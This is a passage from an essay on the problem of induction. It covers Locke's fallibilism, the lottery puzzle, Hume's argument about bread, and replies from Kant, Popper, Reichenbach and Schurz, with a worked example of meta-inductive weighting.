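The main argument for fallibilism is that people know very little by Locke's standard. Locke accepts that while he sits alone writing, he does not know that anyone else exists, although he does not doubt it. People ordinarily use "know" for information that is good enough to act on and pass on, and the word would be almost useless for that purpose if it required Locke's kind of certainty.

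Philosophers now find inductive knowledge so plausible that they reject theories of knowledge that don't allow it. One theory, called sensitivity, holds that a person knows something only if she would not have believed it had it been false. The tester's belief about the next lump fails this condition, because she would still have expected the lump to flatten if it had been brittle. Melchior (2021), in *Sensitivity and Inductive Knowledge Revisited*, reports that people usually take this kind of failure to refute the theory, rather than to show that the tester lacks knowledge.

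Some fallibilists are closer to Locke. Norton, in *Inductive Fallibilism*, emphasises that the sciences have repeatedly corrected earlier results, some of which were false despite strong support from experience. He concludes that we may believe a true proposition about the world but cannot be certain it is true, because our only means of checking it are fallible.

### The lottery puzzle

Fallibilists face a difficulty when a person combines the things she knows. Suppose a warehouse holds a million yellow, heavy, fusible lumps, and the tester knows that exactly one of them is brittle, but not which one. She picks up a lump. The chance that it will flatten when hammered is 999,999 in a million, which is better than the odds on most things that people say they know. If those odds are good enough for knowledge, and the lump is malleable, then she knows that it is. The same is true of each of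 the other malleable lumps. By combining all this knowledge, she could identify the brittle lump without hammering anything.

That is absurd, so something has gone wrong. Philosophers usually present the puzzle with a lottery. However many tickets there are, it seems that nobody knows before the draw that her ticket will lose.

A natural answer is that the tester does not know that any given lump in the warehouse is malleable. A fallibilist who gives this answer has to explain why she does know that the next lump at an ordinary goldsmith's is malleable, where the chance of a brittle one may be no smaller. Locke would say that she doesn't know it there either.

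A fallibilist might instead deny that knowing each of many things puts a person in a position to know all of them together. Suppose each lump has an independent one-in-a-million chance of cracking. The chance that the next million all flatten is then only about 37%. If knowledge is true belief above some threshold of probability, the tester could know of each lump that it will flatten and still have good reason to bet that at least one will crack. In *Inductive Knowledge*, Andrew Bacon (2018) grants that threshold accounts of knowledge give a principled reason for this denial, but he doubts that they are plausible.

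### Law or luck

Bacon begins by comparing two worlds. In one, it is a law that all emeralds are green. In the other, each emerald is green or blue at random, and they all happen to be green. A person who examines a hundred green emeralds has the same experience in both worlds, and she may rationally be equally confident in both. But in the random world she does not know that the next emerald is green, because it could easily have been blue. In the world with the law, Bacon thinks, enough observations would let her know that all emeralds are green.

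For gold, this gives a fallibilist a reason to treat the goldsmith's shop differently from the warehouse. In the warehouse, the tester knows that no law makes every lump malleable. At the goldsmith's there may be such a law, and if her trials have let her know that there is, she knows that the next million lumps are malleable as well as the next one. This resembles Locke's view that a person could be certain about all the untried lumps or about none, but Bacon requires the tester to know a law from experience, while Locke required her to perceive a necessary connection.

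Can anyone know a law from experience, though? Bacon sets out an argument that nobody can:

1. Before looking at any emeralds, a person does not know that the first hundred won't all be green by luck.
2. If she does not know this beforehand, she does not know it after seeing a hundred green emeralds, because that is just what she would see if they were green by luck.
3. So she never knows that there is a law.

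The argument would work equally well with a million instead of a hundred. Anyone who thinks people learn laws from experience has to reject one of the first two steps.

Someone who rejects step 2 holds that the observations teach her more than the colours of the emeralds. The probabilities make this hard to believe. Suppose she starts by giving equal chances to two hypotheses: that a law makes every emerald green, and that each emerald is independently green or blue with equal probability. The chance that the first ten will be green by luck is then about 0.05%. After she sees that all ten are green, this chance doubles to about 0.1%. It would be strange if she could rule out luck now but not before, when it was less likely.

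By the same calculation, the chance that the colours are random has fallen from 50% to about 0.1%, so ten observations have given the law strong support. The puzzle is only whether she now knows that the law is true.

Someone who rejects step 1 holds that she knew from the start that no such run of luck would happen. This may seem reasonable, since many of us would claim to know that a fair coin will not land heads a thousand times in a row. But she surely did not know in advance that a single emerald would not be green by luck. So at some number between one and a hundred, adding one more emerald to the run must turn it into one she knew would not happen by luck. Once she has seen that number of green emeralds, she is in a position to know that the next will be blue unless there is a law, and it is hard to see how she could know that.

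A further problem arises if there are exactly a thousand emeralds and any hundred of them would serve equally well as a sample. If each observation tells her only the colour of one emerald, and she can combine what she knows, then she must already know of every group of a hundred that if they are all green, there is a law. So before opening the box, she knows that either there is a law or fewer than a hundred of the emeralds are green, which means more than 90% are blue. Bacon thinks the best response is to deny that every group of a hundred is an equally good sample. But nothing about the emeralds seems to justify treating them differently.

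Other philosophers have tried to explain inductive knowledge in terms of what is normal. In *Knowledge from Probability*, Goodman and Salow (2021) compare how normal different outcomes would be and explain normality in terms of probability. *Inductive Knowledge And Lotteries* (2020) questions both this approach and theories on which a person knows something only if she could not easily have been wrong. It argues that current versions of both have trouble denying that people know their lottery tickets will lose without also denying obvious cases of inductive knowledge.

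Locke's account avoids these puzzles because assurance comes in degrees. He can say that the tester is almost certain of each lump and less certain of the next million together, without having to find a point at which she begins to know. He does have to deny that she knows her dinner is wholesome, but this seems a small drawback for somebody who has to rely on untested lumps. If one brittle lump in a million would be a disaster, she needs to find out how likely such a lump is, and establishing that she "knows" the next lump is sound doesn't help her do that.

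## Hume's argument that experience gives no reason even for probable belief

Locke's account of judgement assumes that past trials can make a belief about an untried case probable. Hume argued that nobody has any reason to accept that assumption.

Hume first gave the argument in a few short paragraphs of *Of the inference from the impression to the idea*, a section of the *Treatise*. He gave a longer and more careful version in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, which is section 4 of the *Enquiry*. His example there is bread, where Locke had used gold.

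### The dilemma

Hume divides the things people reason about into relations of ideas and matters of fact. People can discover relations of ideas, which include everything in geometry and arithmetic, by thought alone, and these would hold even if nature contained no triangles. The opposite of a matter of fact is always conceivable. For example, we can understand the proposition that the sun will not rise tomorrow, however sure we are that it is false.

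Hume says that people rely on cause and effect when they believe a matter of fact that they neither perceive nor remember. A man who thinks that his friend is in France may give a letter as his reason, since he takes it to be an effect of the friend's being there. People learn what causes what only from experience. Even with perfect powers of reasoning, Adam could not have worked out on his first day from water's fluidity and transparency that it would suffocate him. Locke would have agreed, since he thought that nobody could see from gold's colour and weight that it was malleable.

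Hume then asks what entitles people to go beyond the experience they have. Applied to a loaf, his argument runs roughly like this:

1. A person has eaten many loaves of a certain appearance, and all of them nourished her. She infers that the next loaf of that appearance will nourish her.
2. This inference presupposes the uniformity principle, the assumption that unobserved cases resemble observed ones.
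3. So she has a reason for the inference only if there is a good argument for the uniformity principle.
4. Every argument is either demonstrative, meaning that nobody can deny its conclusion without contradiction, or probable, meaning that it relies on experience of matters of fact.
5. Anyone can deny the uniformity principle without contradiction, so no demonstrative argument proves it.
6. Every probable argument presupposes the uniformity principle, so a probable argument for it would be circular.
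7. A circular argument gives no reason to believe its conclusion.
8. So there is no good argument for the uniformity principle, and she has no reason to expect the next loaf to nourish her.

Hume argues that denying uniformity involves no contradiction, because anyone can imagine the course of nature changing. Something that looked exactly like snow might fall from the clouds but taste of salt or burn like fire. All the trees might flourish in December and decay in June. The person with the loaf could make her inference deductively valid by adding the premise that all bread that looks like this nourishes. But then she would need a reason to believe that premise, which goes much further beyond her experience than the conclusion about one loaf.

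Her record of being right cannot justify her expectation, though most people would defend it that way. Suppose she has expected bread to nourish her ten thousand times and was right every time. To conclude that she will be right tomorrow, she has to assume that tomorrow's case will resemble those past ones, which is what she was trying to establish. Lipton, in *Waiting for Hume*, recalls that this part of the argument hit him particularly hard, because induction's track record had seemed the only good reason to trust it.

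She might reply that bread has some hidden power to nourish, and that past loaves could not have nourished her without it. Hume grants this for the sake of argument. But she can observe only the new loaf's colour, weight and consistency, and her experience shows at most that the loaves she ate had the power when she ate them. If she says that this power has always gone with this appearance, she is again arguing from past loaves to a new one. Rye bread made from grain infected with the fungus ergot can look much like wholesome bread, yet it has poisoned whole communities.

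The uniformity principle is vague, and if it means that things that look alike are alike in every way, it is false. Hume himself remarks that nothing is so alike as eggs, yet nobody expects all eggs to taste the same. But the difficulty he raises does not depend on this principle, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers often state the argument without it. The next loaf could fail to nourish without contradiction, so nobody can demonstrate that it will nourish. Anyone who argues from experience that it will is still passing from observed cases to an unobserved one, which is the kind of step in question. This version takes more care to show exactly how the reasoning is circular.

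### What Hume adds to Locke

Locke and Hume agree that nobody can prove that the next loaf will nourish or that the next lump of gold will flatten. They also agree that experience gives certainty about the things tested, but Hume states this limit more carefully. He says that past experience informs us only about the precise objects we observed and the "precise period of time" when we observed them. He thus avoids Locke's slip of claiming to know that a lump is malleable when he has only seen it flatten once.

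Locke and Hume disagree about probability. Millican, in *Hume's Sceptical Doubts concerning Induction*, explains that Locke thought of all reasoning as a chain of intermediate ideas linking a premise to a conclusion. Even in a probable argument, on Locke's view, the reasoner perceives a connection at each link. Hume asks for the intermediate idea that links the loaves already eaten to the next one, and says he cannot find it. Millican thinks Locke's view of probable reasoning was Hume's main target.

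An example that is not Hume's shows how his argument can apply to probability as well as certainty. The hypothesis that bread always nourishes and the hypothesis that it nourishes until midnight tonight and is poisonous afterwards both imply that every loaf eaten so far was nourishing. If a person thought them equally likely before she ate any bread, ten thousand nourishing loaves give her no reason to change her mind, although they do count heavily against the hypothesis that half of all loaves are poisonous. Locke would call the midnight hypothesis wildly improbable, as would everyone else, but if they defend that judgement by saying that food has never turned poisonous at midnight before, they are relying on another past regularity.

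Hume also argues from repetition, less convincingly. People become confident only after many uniform trials, but if reason produced their confidence, he says, it would be as strong after one trial as after a hundred exactly like it. However, a hundred nourishing loaves are stronger evidence against luck than one is, as with the green emeralds. This reasoning still requires an assumption about how tried and untried loaves are related. Millican thinks it is a major gap in the argument that Hume never considers whether mathematical reasoning about probability could provide a foundation for induction, although Millican finds that possibility highly questionable.

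Lipton distinguishes the two kinds of doubt by asking whether anyone could live with them. If induction yields only probability, people can live with that, because probability is enough for rational choice. Lipton makes this comparison with Descartes rather than Locke, but Locke's doubt is plainly of this liveable kind. Someone who thinks that bread will very probably nourish her and that hemlock will very probably kill her has good reason to choose the bread. When Lipton's students write that Hume showed we can never be absolutely certain about the future, he tells them that they have described "Hume the plumber". Hume's actual dilemma, as Lipton reads it, leaves her with no reason to prefer any prediction to any other, and so no reason to trust science over the inspection of animal entrails. Nor can she play safe by refusing both the bread and the hemlock, since she has no reason to expect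 any particular result from going without food.

### Why nobody found the dilemma sooner

Philosophers had worried about induction long before Hume. Sextus Empiricus, a Greek sceptic of about the second century, argued that if someone infers a universal claim after examining only some particular cases, one of the cases left out may contradict it, and that no one can examine every case because the cases are unlimited.

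The *Port-Royal Logic*, a French textbook that Antoine Arnauld and Pierre Nicole first published in 1662, describes a case where this happened. Water poured into a bent tube with two upright arms settles at the same level in both, even when one arm is wider than the other. People had confirmed this in many trials and took it to be a general truth. Then someone tried a tube with one extremely narrow arm, and the water stood higher on that side. Water clings to glass and climbs it, rising about three centimetres in a tube a millimetre across. The earlier experimenters had varied the width of the arms but had not tried one narrow enough to show this effect.

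Sextus and the textbook show that an incomplete survey can mislead, as Locke also believed, but they don't show that it gives no support. Everyone who accepted the new result corrected one induction with another, because they expected the next narrow tube to behave like the first few.

Since the dilemma is so short and uses nothing that earlier philosophers lacked, Lipton asks why nobody found it before Hume. He begins with Hume's own suggestion that earlier philosophers cared only about demonstration and neglected probability. This may explain why many of them ignored induction, but others, including Descartes and Leibniz, raised doubts about it and still missed the dilemma.

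Ian Hacking argues that while philosophers believed in necessary connections between causes and effects, they could worry about whether they had found the right ones, but not about induction as such. On his account, the sceptical problem arose when people came to think that there were no such connections, "not even unknown ones". Lipton objects that Berkeley and Malebranche denied that natural objects have any power over one another, Malebranche decades before Hume, but neither found the problem. He also points out that Hume's argument doesn't require denying necessary connections. Even if the power in past loaves necessarily nourished people, a new loaf with the same appearance might lack that power.

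Milton's explanation, that the problem of induction could not arise while philosophers believed in real universals, fits the Aristotelians well. But it can't be complete, because Locke rejected real universals and still thought that experience made predictions probable.

Lipton proposes that Hume had both a motive and an opportunity to discover the problem of induction. The motive was his wish to show that instinct rather than reason governs most human thought. Showing that induction is uncertain was not enough for this, because uncertain reasoning is still reasoning. The opportunity came from his belief that people can learn about what they have not observed only through induction. Malebranche and Berkeley could appeal to God to guarantee the order of nature, but Hume allowed himself nothing outside induction to support it, so he was well placed to notice the circle. It also helped that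 he thought about everyday predictions. People can check whether yesterday's bread nourished them as expected, so they are tempted to cite that record in defence of induction, and the circle is then easy to see, whereas they have no such record for theories about things too small to observe.

Lipton admits that he is no historian and that his speculations may be anachronistic, but the way Hume presented the argument gives them some support. Millican, in *Hume's 'Scepticism' about Induction*, notes that in the *Treatise* the argument takes up only about six short paragraphs, in the middle of a search for the origin of the idea of necessary connection, and mainly serves to introduce Hume's theory of belief. Hume seems to have realised only afterwards how important it was. In the *Abstract*, a summary of the *Treatise* that he published anonymously in 1740, he gave it eight of the 35 paragraphs.

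### Custom, and rules for better and worse inferences

Hume argues that custom or habit, not reason, leads people from past loaves to a belief about the next one. When a person has often found two things together, such as flame and heat, the sight of one makes her think of the other without reflection. A familiar word calls up its meaning in the same way, and she can hardly prevent it. Hume adds that the sight of the flame is vivid and passes some of its vividness to the idea of heat. For him, a belief is an idea made vivid in this way, so she expects the fire to be hot rather than merely imagining it.

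This account explains why a hundred trials affect people more than one does, since habits grow with repetition. It also covers children and animals. A child who has burned his hand in a candle flame keeps it away from every candle afterwards, and nobody supposes that he first proved that the future will resemble the past. Hume thinks that such expectations are as unavoidable as loving someone who treats us well, and that it is better for them to come from instinct, because reasoning is slow and fallible.

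But a habit can be a bad one. A man who fell ill after eating bread on a Friday might come to dread bread on Fridays. Hume therefore gives eight rules, later in the *Treatise*, for judging what causes what. The first three require a cause to be close to its effect in space and time, to come before it, and to be constantly joined with it. The fourth is that the same cause always produces the same effect, and that the same effect never has a different cause. The others help people to find out which feature of a thing does the work:

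- If different things have the same effect, the cause is something they share. Bread, rice and potatoes all give people energy, so it makes sense to look for a common ingredient, which turns out to be starch.
- If similar things have different effects, the cause lies in some respect in which they differ. When one of two similar loaves makes people ill, they should compare the grain.
- If an effect grows or shrinks with its cause, it is made up of several effects, which come from the different parts of the cause.
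- If something can exist complete for a time without the effect, it is not the whole cause. Gunpowder can sit in a barrel for years, so an explosion needs a spark as well.

Elsewhere Hume says that a wise man proportions his belief to the evidence, and he calls arguments from experience "proofs" when they leave no room for doubt, such as the argument that all men must die. In practice he ranks predictions much as Locke did, and his "proofs" correspond to Locke's "assurance". But the rules cannot answer his dilemma. The rule that the same cause always has the same effect is a version of the uniformity principle, and Hume says we get it from experience. The rules help someone who already trusts induction to do it well, but they give no one else a reason to trust it.

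### Did Hume mean that induction is unjustified?

Hume still relied on experience when he ate bread. He writes, "As an agent, I am quite satisfied in the point", and says that only "a fool or madman" would dispute the authority of experience. For much of his career, he also drew conclusions from experience about politics, economics and religion. If he thought those conclusions were no better than their opposites, he was deeply inconsistent.

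Don Garrett and David Owen avoid this result by reading Hume's argument as a psychological one, which concludes that reasoning does not produce beliefs about the unobserved. They disagree about what Hume means by "reason". Owen thinks Hume means reasoning through a chain of intermediate ideas, as Locke described it, and is denying that people reach their predictions this way. Garrett thinks "reason" is Hume's ordinary name for the faculty of making inferences. On this view, expecting the next loaf to nourish is itself a piece of reasoning, but no further reasoning causes it.

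There is good evidence for a reading of this sort. Hume introduces the argument in the *Treatise* by asking whether experience produces the idea "by means of the understanding or imagination", which is a question about causes, and he concludes that reason does not "determine" the mind. His example of the child and the candle also fits this reading. The child knows no argument for uniformity, which is excellent evidence that no argument produces his fear of candles but poor evidence that no argument could justify it, since a philosopher might later find one.

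Millican replies that the dilemma makes little sense as psychology. Hume rules out only the good arguments there could be for the uniformity principle. But people often believe things because of bad arguments, so to show that no reasoning produces the belief, he should have ruled those out too. Millican's example is Hume's friend Richard Price, who thought it self-evident that every event has a cause, and inferred that a constant run of events must come from causes that operate constantly. Hume would have called this a fallacy, but a person could still come to expect regularity by reasoning this way. Since Hume considers only good arguments, his question is more likely whether people have any good reason for the belief. Later in the *Treatise*, he says that after observing a constant conjunction "we have no reason to draw any inference" about further cases.

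Millican nevertheless rejects the extreme sceptical reading, which Barry Stroud summed up by saying that all beliefs about the unobserved are "tied for last place" in reasonableness. He thinks Hume meant to show that induction has no independent rational support, but did not conclude that people should give it up. That conclusion would require Hume to assume that a method deserves trust only if some further argument supports it, and Millican takes this to be a prejudice Hume wanted people to discard. In the last section of the *Enquiry*, Hume complains that a person who began by doubting all his faculties, as Descartes recommended, would have nothing left to answer the doubt with. So he gives our natural faculties some initial trust and asks the sceptic for reasons to withdraw it. The dilemma then becomes a reason for modesty, especially about subjects as remote from ordinary experience as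 the origin of worlds.

Millican's reading seems the best of these, because it takes the dilemma at face value and explains why Hume went on relying on experience. On this reading, though, Hume still has to explain why people should trust the habit that makes them expect bread to nourish but distrust the one that makes a man afraid of bread on Fridays, when no independent argument supports either. He answers that the first kind of habit is permanent, irresistible and universal, and that human life would collapse without it. That may explain why nobody can give it up, but a sceptic will say that an irresistible habit can still mislead.

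The problem remains even if Hume was only doing psychology. Someone else can take his premises, add that an inference is unjustified when no good argument supports it, and reach the sceptical conclusion about the loaf. To resist that conclusion, a person has to find fault with one of Hume's premises or show that an inference can be justified without such an argument.

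## Answers to Hume, and what each would restore

Philosophers have attacked Hume's argument about the loaf at almost every step, and their answers differ in how much they would restore. An answer might make a person certain that the next loaf will nourish her, or show that it probably will. Or it might show only that expecting bread to nourish her is her best policy, without giving her any reason to think the policy will work. A walker lost in fog follows a policy of this last kind if she heads towards a faint whistle because she has nothing better to go on, with no idea whether it will lead her home.

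### Kant: causal order as a condition of experience

Hume recognised only two kinds of argument, demonstrative and probable. Immanuel Kant rejected this premise in his *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). He thought people can establish some claims without relying on experience, even though denying them involves no contradiction. He called such claims synthetic a priori, and he included among them the claim that every event follows from some cause according to a rule.

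Kant asks what must be true for people to experience events at all. Someone looking over a house can see the roof and the door in either order, but when she watches a ship drift downstream, she has to see it upstream first. Her perceptions come one after another in both cases, yet she takes only the ship to have changed. Kant argues that she can draw this distinction only if she treats the order of the ship's positions as fixed by a rule. Without the concept of a cause, she would have no experience of events, and so no past meals to reason from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a reversal of Hume's programme, since Hume had tried to explain the concept of cause through experience.

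The main objection is that the principle is too general to help with the loaf. If every event has a cause, a poisoning by bread has one too, such as ergot in the grain. The person at the table needs to know whether this loaf contains the same causes as the others it resembles. Kant accepted that people need experience to learn particular laws. His defenders can reply that the principle at least assures her that there are laws to find, but it doesn't tell her whether she has found the right one.

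So Kant would restore certainty, but only about the principle that every event has a cause. (Even that is now doubtful. On the usual interpretation of quantum mechanics, nothing determines when a particular radioactive atom will decay.)

### Inference to the best explanation

David Armstrong, Laurence BonJour and John Foster also think that Hume left out a kind of argument, but they aim only at probability. They rely on inference to the best explanation, which concludes that whatever best explains the evidence is probably true. If a coin lands heads a hundred times in a row, it could be fair, but a fair coin would do this about once in a million trillion trillion attempts. A much better explanation is that the coin is biased. Armstrong regards this kind of inference as "part of what it is to be rational", so he thinks it needs no support from experience.

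Applied to bread, the argument has two stages. First, it is very unlikely that ten thousand loaves all nourished people by luck, so some law of nature must be responsible. The law has to be more than the fact that all bread nourishes, because facts about future loaves don't explain why past ones nourished people. These philosophers therefore suppose that something in nature makes bread nourishing. Second, the best candidate is a law that covers all bread, including the next loaf.

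The second stage is the weak one, because a law that makes bread nourish only until midnight tonight would explain every past loaf equally well. Foster replies that a law restricted to one period is "inherently more puzzling" than one that holds at all times, because people would wonder why it stops. *The Impact of Meta-Induction* (2021) objects that this presupposes the uniformity of nature. Someone who thought nature's laws change radically from time to time might find the restricted law the better explanation.

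Foster could insist that restricted laws are worse explanations whatever anyone believes about nature. But then he would need a reason to think less puzzling explanations are more often true. He can't cite their past success, because that would be an induction. If he had such a reason, his answer would make it probable that the next loaf will nourish, and perhaps that all similar loaves will.

### Defending induction by induction

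Hume argued that induction's past success cannot justify induction, because the argument would be circular and a circular argument gives no reason to believe its conclusion. Several philosophers, including Richard Braithwaite, Max Black, James Van Cleve and David Papineau, reject that last premise for at least one kind of circular argument.

An argument is premise-circular if its conclusion is already among its premises, as in "bread nourishes because bread nourishes". The argument from induction's record starts from the premise that most past inductions succeeded, which a sceptic about the future can accept, and concludes that inductions succeed in general. It isn't premise-circular, but it uses induction to get from the premise to the conclusion. Philosophers therefore call it rule-circular.

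Defenders add that deduction has the same problem. In a dialogue by Lewis Carroll, a Tortoise accepts a premise, and accepts that if it is true then a conclusion is true, but refuses to accept the conclusion. Achilles persuades him to add a further premise, that anyone who accepts the first two must accept the conclusion. The Tortoise agrees and still won't draw the conclusion. No argument can move someone who refuses to use the rule it depends on. Perhaps, then, we can ask only that a very basic rule support itself.

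Wesley Salmon objected that bad rules can support themselves too. For example, a gambler might always bet against whichever colour has come up more often, because he thinks the other colour is due. He is a counter-inductivist, because he expects the opposite of what has usually happened. When his friends point out that he has lost all year, he replies that his method is due to succeed because it has usually failed. His premise is true, and he has applied his rule to its own record, as the inductivist does.

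Papineau accepts the parallel and says that the inductive defence is "not supposed to do very much". It cannot convert the gambler or a sceptic, but people who trust induction can use it to check whether their beliefs fit together. Those beliefs might have conflicted, because if most past inductions had failed, an inductivist would have had to conclude that induction is unreliable. The gambler expects past results to reverse, so he can trust his method only while it is failing, and a winning year would oblige him to expect losses.

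That position is peculiar, but that does not show that induction will do better than the gambler tomorrow. So only people who already trust induction could use the inductive defence to support beliefs about what is probable.

### Reliabilism

Van Cleve's version of the inductive defence depends on reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer cannot show that the process is reliable. Reliabilism rejects Hume's premise that a person has a reason for her inference only if there is a good argument for the uniformity principle. On this view, Hume's burnt child is justified in avoiding candles if habits like his usually lead to the truth. People could then use induction to learn that induction is reliable, without having to know this first.

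A reliabilist can say that induction justifies beliefs if the world suits it, but the gambler can say the same about his method. Suppose, for example, that loaves are alternately poisonous and nourishing, beginning with a poisonous one. A simple inductivist predicts whichever result has been more common so far, and predicts "nourishing" when there is a tie. She will be wrong about every loaf, while someone who always predicts the opposite will be right. A cleverer inductivist would notice the alternation, but she would be using a different inductive rule, which could fail in some other world.

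Reliabilists reply that a belief can be justified even if the person who holds it can't prove that it is, just as people can see without understanding optics. This is a reasonable answer to whether ordinary people have justified beliefs about bread, but it doesn't help someone decide which method to use. If induction is reliable, reliabilism restores justified beliefs about what will probably happen, but nobody can check whether induction is reliable without using it.

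### Strawson: what "reasonable" means

P. F. Strawson thought it was confused to ask for a justification of induction. We can consult the law to find out whether an act is legal, but it makes no sense to ask whether the legal system as a whole is legal, because there is no further law to consult. Similarly, he argued, we can ask whether a belief has enough evidence behind it, but not whether it is reasonable to rely on evidence, because that is what "being reasonable" means. A person who has eaten thousands of loaves in varied circumstances therefore has a good reason to expect the next one to nourish her. Like the reliabilists, Strawson denies that she also needs an argument that nature is uniform.

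BonJour objects that she wanted a reason to think her belief is likely to be true, and a fact about the word "reasonable" does not give her one. Imagine a country where people call a belief "reasonable" when it agrees with what they read in animal entrails. Strawson could correctly reply that they mean something different by the word, but a hungry traveller who visits both that country and ours would still want to know which kind of reasonableness will keep her from being poisoned.

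Strawson accepts that whether induction will keep working is a separate, factual question. His answer entitles her to call her belief reasonable, and even probable if "probable" means "well supported by the usual standards", but it does not show that most beliefs of this kind will turn out to be true.

### Popper: science without induction

Karl Popper accepted Hume's argument but denied that science uses induction. On his view, scientists propose bold conjectures and try to refute them by deduction. If a theory implies that a lump of gold will flatten but the lump cracks, the theory is false. If the lump flattens, the theory has survived a test, but Popper thought it was no more probable than before.

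This leaves the problem of how to act. The theory that bread always nourishes and the theory that it nourishes only until midnight have both survived every test so far. Under Popper's logic, a person should reject refuted theories, but she has no basis for choosing which of these two to rely on at breakfast. Refutation is also a poor guide to action. One loaf contaminated with ergot refutes the claim that all bread nourishes, but it is not foolish to keep eating bread after learning this.

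Popper said that some theories are better "corroborated" than others, meaning that they have survived more severe tests. If corroboration only records how a theory has performed, someone choosing her breakfast still needs a reason to think that past performance matters to the next case. If it also indicates how the theory will perform, Popper has reintroduced induction. In an abstract on PhilPapers, Danny Frederick argues that Popper's advice about action is inconsistent with his solution to the problem of induction. Nicholas Maxwell, in another abstract there, observes that we trust our lives to tested theories whenever we fly or cross a bridge.

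If Popper is right, science can do without reasons to believe its predictions. But his answer restores neither certainty nor probability about the next loaf, and it doesn't clearly justify relying on well-tested theories.

### Reichenbach: if any method works, induction does

Hans Reichenbach also accepted that nobody can show induction to be reliable, but he thought people could have a good reason to use it anyway. He compared them to a gravely ill patient whose doctor doesn't know whether an operation will save him but knows that nothing else will. The patient has good reason to have the operation even if he has no idea how likely it is to work. Reichenbach thus denied that people need an argument for uniformity before they have a reason to make inductive inferences.

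To show that induction resembles the operation, he had to define success. Suppose a person records what proportion of loaves have been nourishing so far. As the number of loaves grows, this proportion may settle down towards a fixed value, which mathematicians call its limit. Reichenbach took the aim of induction to be finding such limits. His method, the straight rule, is to assume that the limit is close to the proportion observed so far. His argument is then short:

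1. Either the proportion has a limit or it does not.
2. If it has one, the straight rule will eventually come as close to it as anyone likes and stay there, because that is what having a limit means.
3. If it has none, no method can find it.
4. So if any method can find the limit, the straight rule will.

This argument is valid and assumes nothing about nature, but it achieves very little, because many other rules also find the limit if there is one. Someone could predict that all bread is poisonous until she has seen a million loaves, then switch to the straight rule, and she would find the limit just as surely. Her predictions about the first million loaves could have been anything, so the argument gives no reason to prefer one prediction about tomorrow's loaf to another.

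Finding a limit also differs from predicting what will happen. When loaves alternate between poisonous and nourishing, the straight rule gives the correct limit of one half, but the simple inductivist still gets every loaf wrong. Conversely, people can sometimes predict perfectly when there is no limit. Suppose one nourishing loaf is followed by two poisonous ones, four nourishing, eight poisonous, and so on. The proportion of nourishing loaves swings forever between about one third and two thirds, but anyone who notices the doubling can predict every loaf.

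So if success means accurate prediction, another method may succeed where the straight rule fails. Hilary Putnam showed that the same is true of every inductive method. In a world where each loaf turns out to be the opposite of what a method predicts, that method always fails, but a rival who works out its prediction and reverses it always succeeds.

Reichenbach argued that if a soothsayer could really see the future, an inductivist would notice her record and infer that her predictions could be trusted. Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, points out that Reichenbach never made this idea precise. Reichenbach did not show that an inductivist who listened to the soothsayer would do as well as she did.

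He also ignored what someone could lose by trying. In one of his comparisons, a man fishing in an unexplored part of the sea does better to cast his net than to be sure of catching nothing. Marc Lange objects that if the fisherman might lose something important in the attempt, such as his boat, he may do better to stay at home.

### Schurz: applying induction to methods

Gerhard Schurz developed Reichenbach's reply about the soothsayer into a theorem. He distinguishes object-induction, which uses past events to predict others, such as the effects of bread, from meta-induction, which chooses or combines prediction methods according to their past success. The learner in his theorem considers only accessible methods, those whose current predictions and past records she can see. This restriction avoids Putnam's problem, because if the rival who reverses her usual method is accessible, she can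 use the rival's predictions.

Copying whichever method has the best record so far is the obvious way to do this, but it can fail badly. Suppose one adviser always predicts "yes", another always predicts "no", and each event turns out the opposite of whatever the learner predicts. She is wrong every time, although one of the advisers must be right at least half the time. Something similar can happen in a stock market bubble, when so many investors follow a successful tip that the price collapses. *The Impact of Meta-Induction* describes a computer simulation in which a learner copied whichever of four methods was leading, and each method went wrong whenever she copied it. Her success rate fell towards zero, while theirs averaged 75%.

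Schurz's learner avoids this by taking a weighted average of all the predictions, so she is never completely committed to one adviser. The following example uses a simplified version of the method. Three advisers predict whether each loaf will nourish. An inductivist always says yes, a counter-inductivist always says no, and an astrologer alternates between yes and no. Each starts with a weight of 1, and the learner halves an adviser's weight after every mistake. Her forecast is the share of the total weight that belongs to advisers who say yes. Suppose that all five loaves nourish:

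| Loaf | Weight of inductivist | Weight of counter-inductivist | Weight of astrologer | Astrologer says | Learner's forecast that it nourishes | Her error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes | 67% | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | No | 40% | 0.60 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | Yes | 86% | 0.14 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/2 | No | 62% | 0.38 |
| 5 | 1 | 1/16 | 1/4 | Yes | 95% | 0.05 |

Her errors add up to about 1.5 so far. If the inductivist never makes a mistake, the learner's total error can never exceed about 2.2, however many loaves she tries. A bad forecast means that advisers with a large share of the weight were wrong, so halving their weights greatly reduces the total weight. But the total weight can never fall below the inductivist's weight, which stays at 1, so the learner can't make many bad forecasts. After a thousand loaves, her average error would be at most about 0.0022.

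Halving is too harsh a penalty when even the best adviser often makes mistakes. The version in Schurz's theorem uses gentler penalties in longer runs and draws on earlier results in machine learning. Let the success rate be one minus the average error. If there are *m* methods and *n* rounds, the learner's success rate is at least

best method's success rate − 1.78 × √(ln *m* / *n*),

where ln is the natural logarithm. With ten methods, she is at most 27 percentage points behind the best of them after 100 rounds, 8.5 points behind after 1,000 and 2.7 points behind after 10,000. In the long run, the gap shrinks to nothing. These are worst cases, and in realistic trials her average shortfall was about a twentieth of the maximum. The theorem holds for every possible sequence of events, including ones designed to trick her.

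### Why the theorem does not promise success

The theorem guarantees the learner's success only relative to the methods she consults. If the best of ten methods has a success rate of 95% over 10,000 rounds, hers is at least 92.3%. If the best manages only 50%, the theorem guarantees her only 47.3%, and she could do better by ignoring them all and forecasting 50% each time. In a world where no available method predicts well, she won't predict well either. Schurz accepts this, and recommends adding meta-induction to good methods rather than replacing them with it.

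The guarantee also concerns only averages. A shortfall of 2.7 points over 10,000 loaves could mean that the learner was completely wrong about 270 loaves that the best adviser judged correctly, and she cannot use the theorem to predict which ones. With ten methods, it guarantees nothing for the first seven rounds. It also assumes that she can keep playing after a mistake, but eating a poisonous loaf might kill her.

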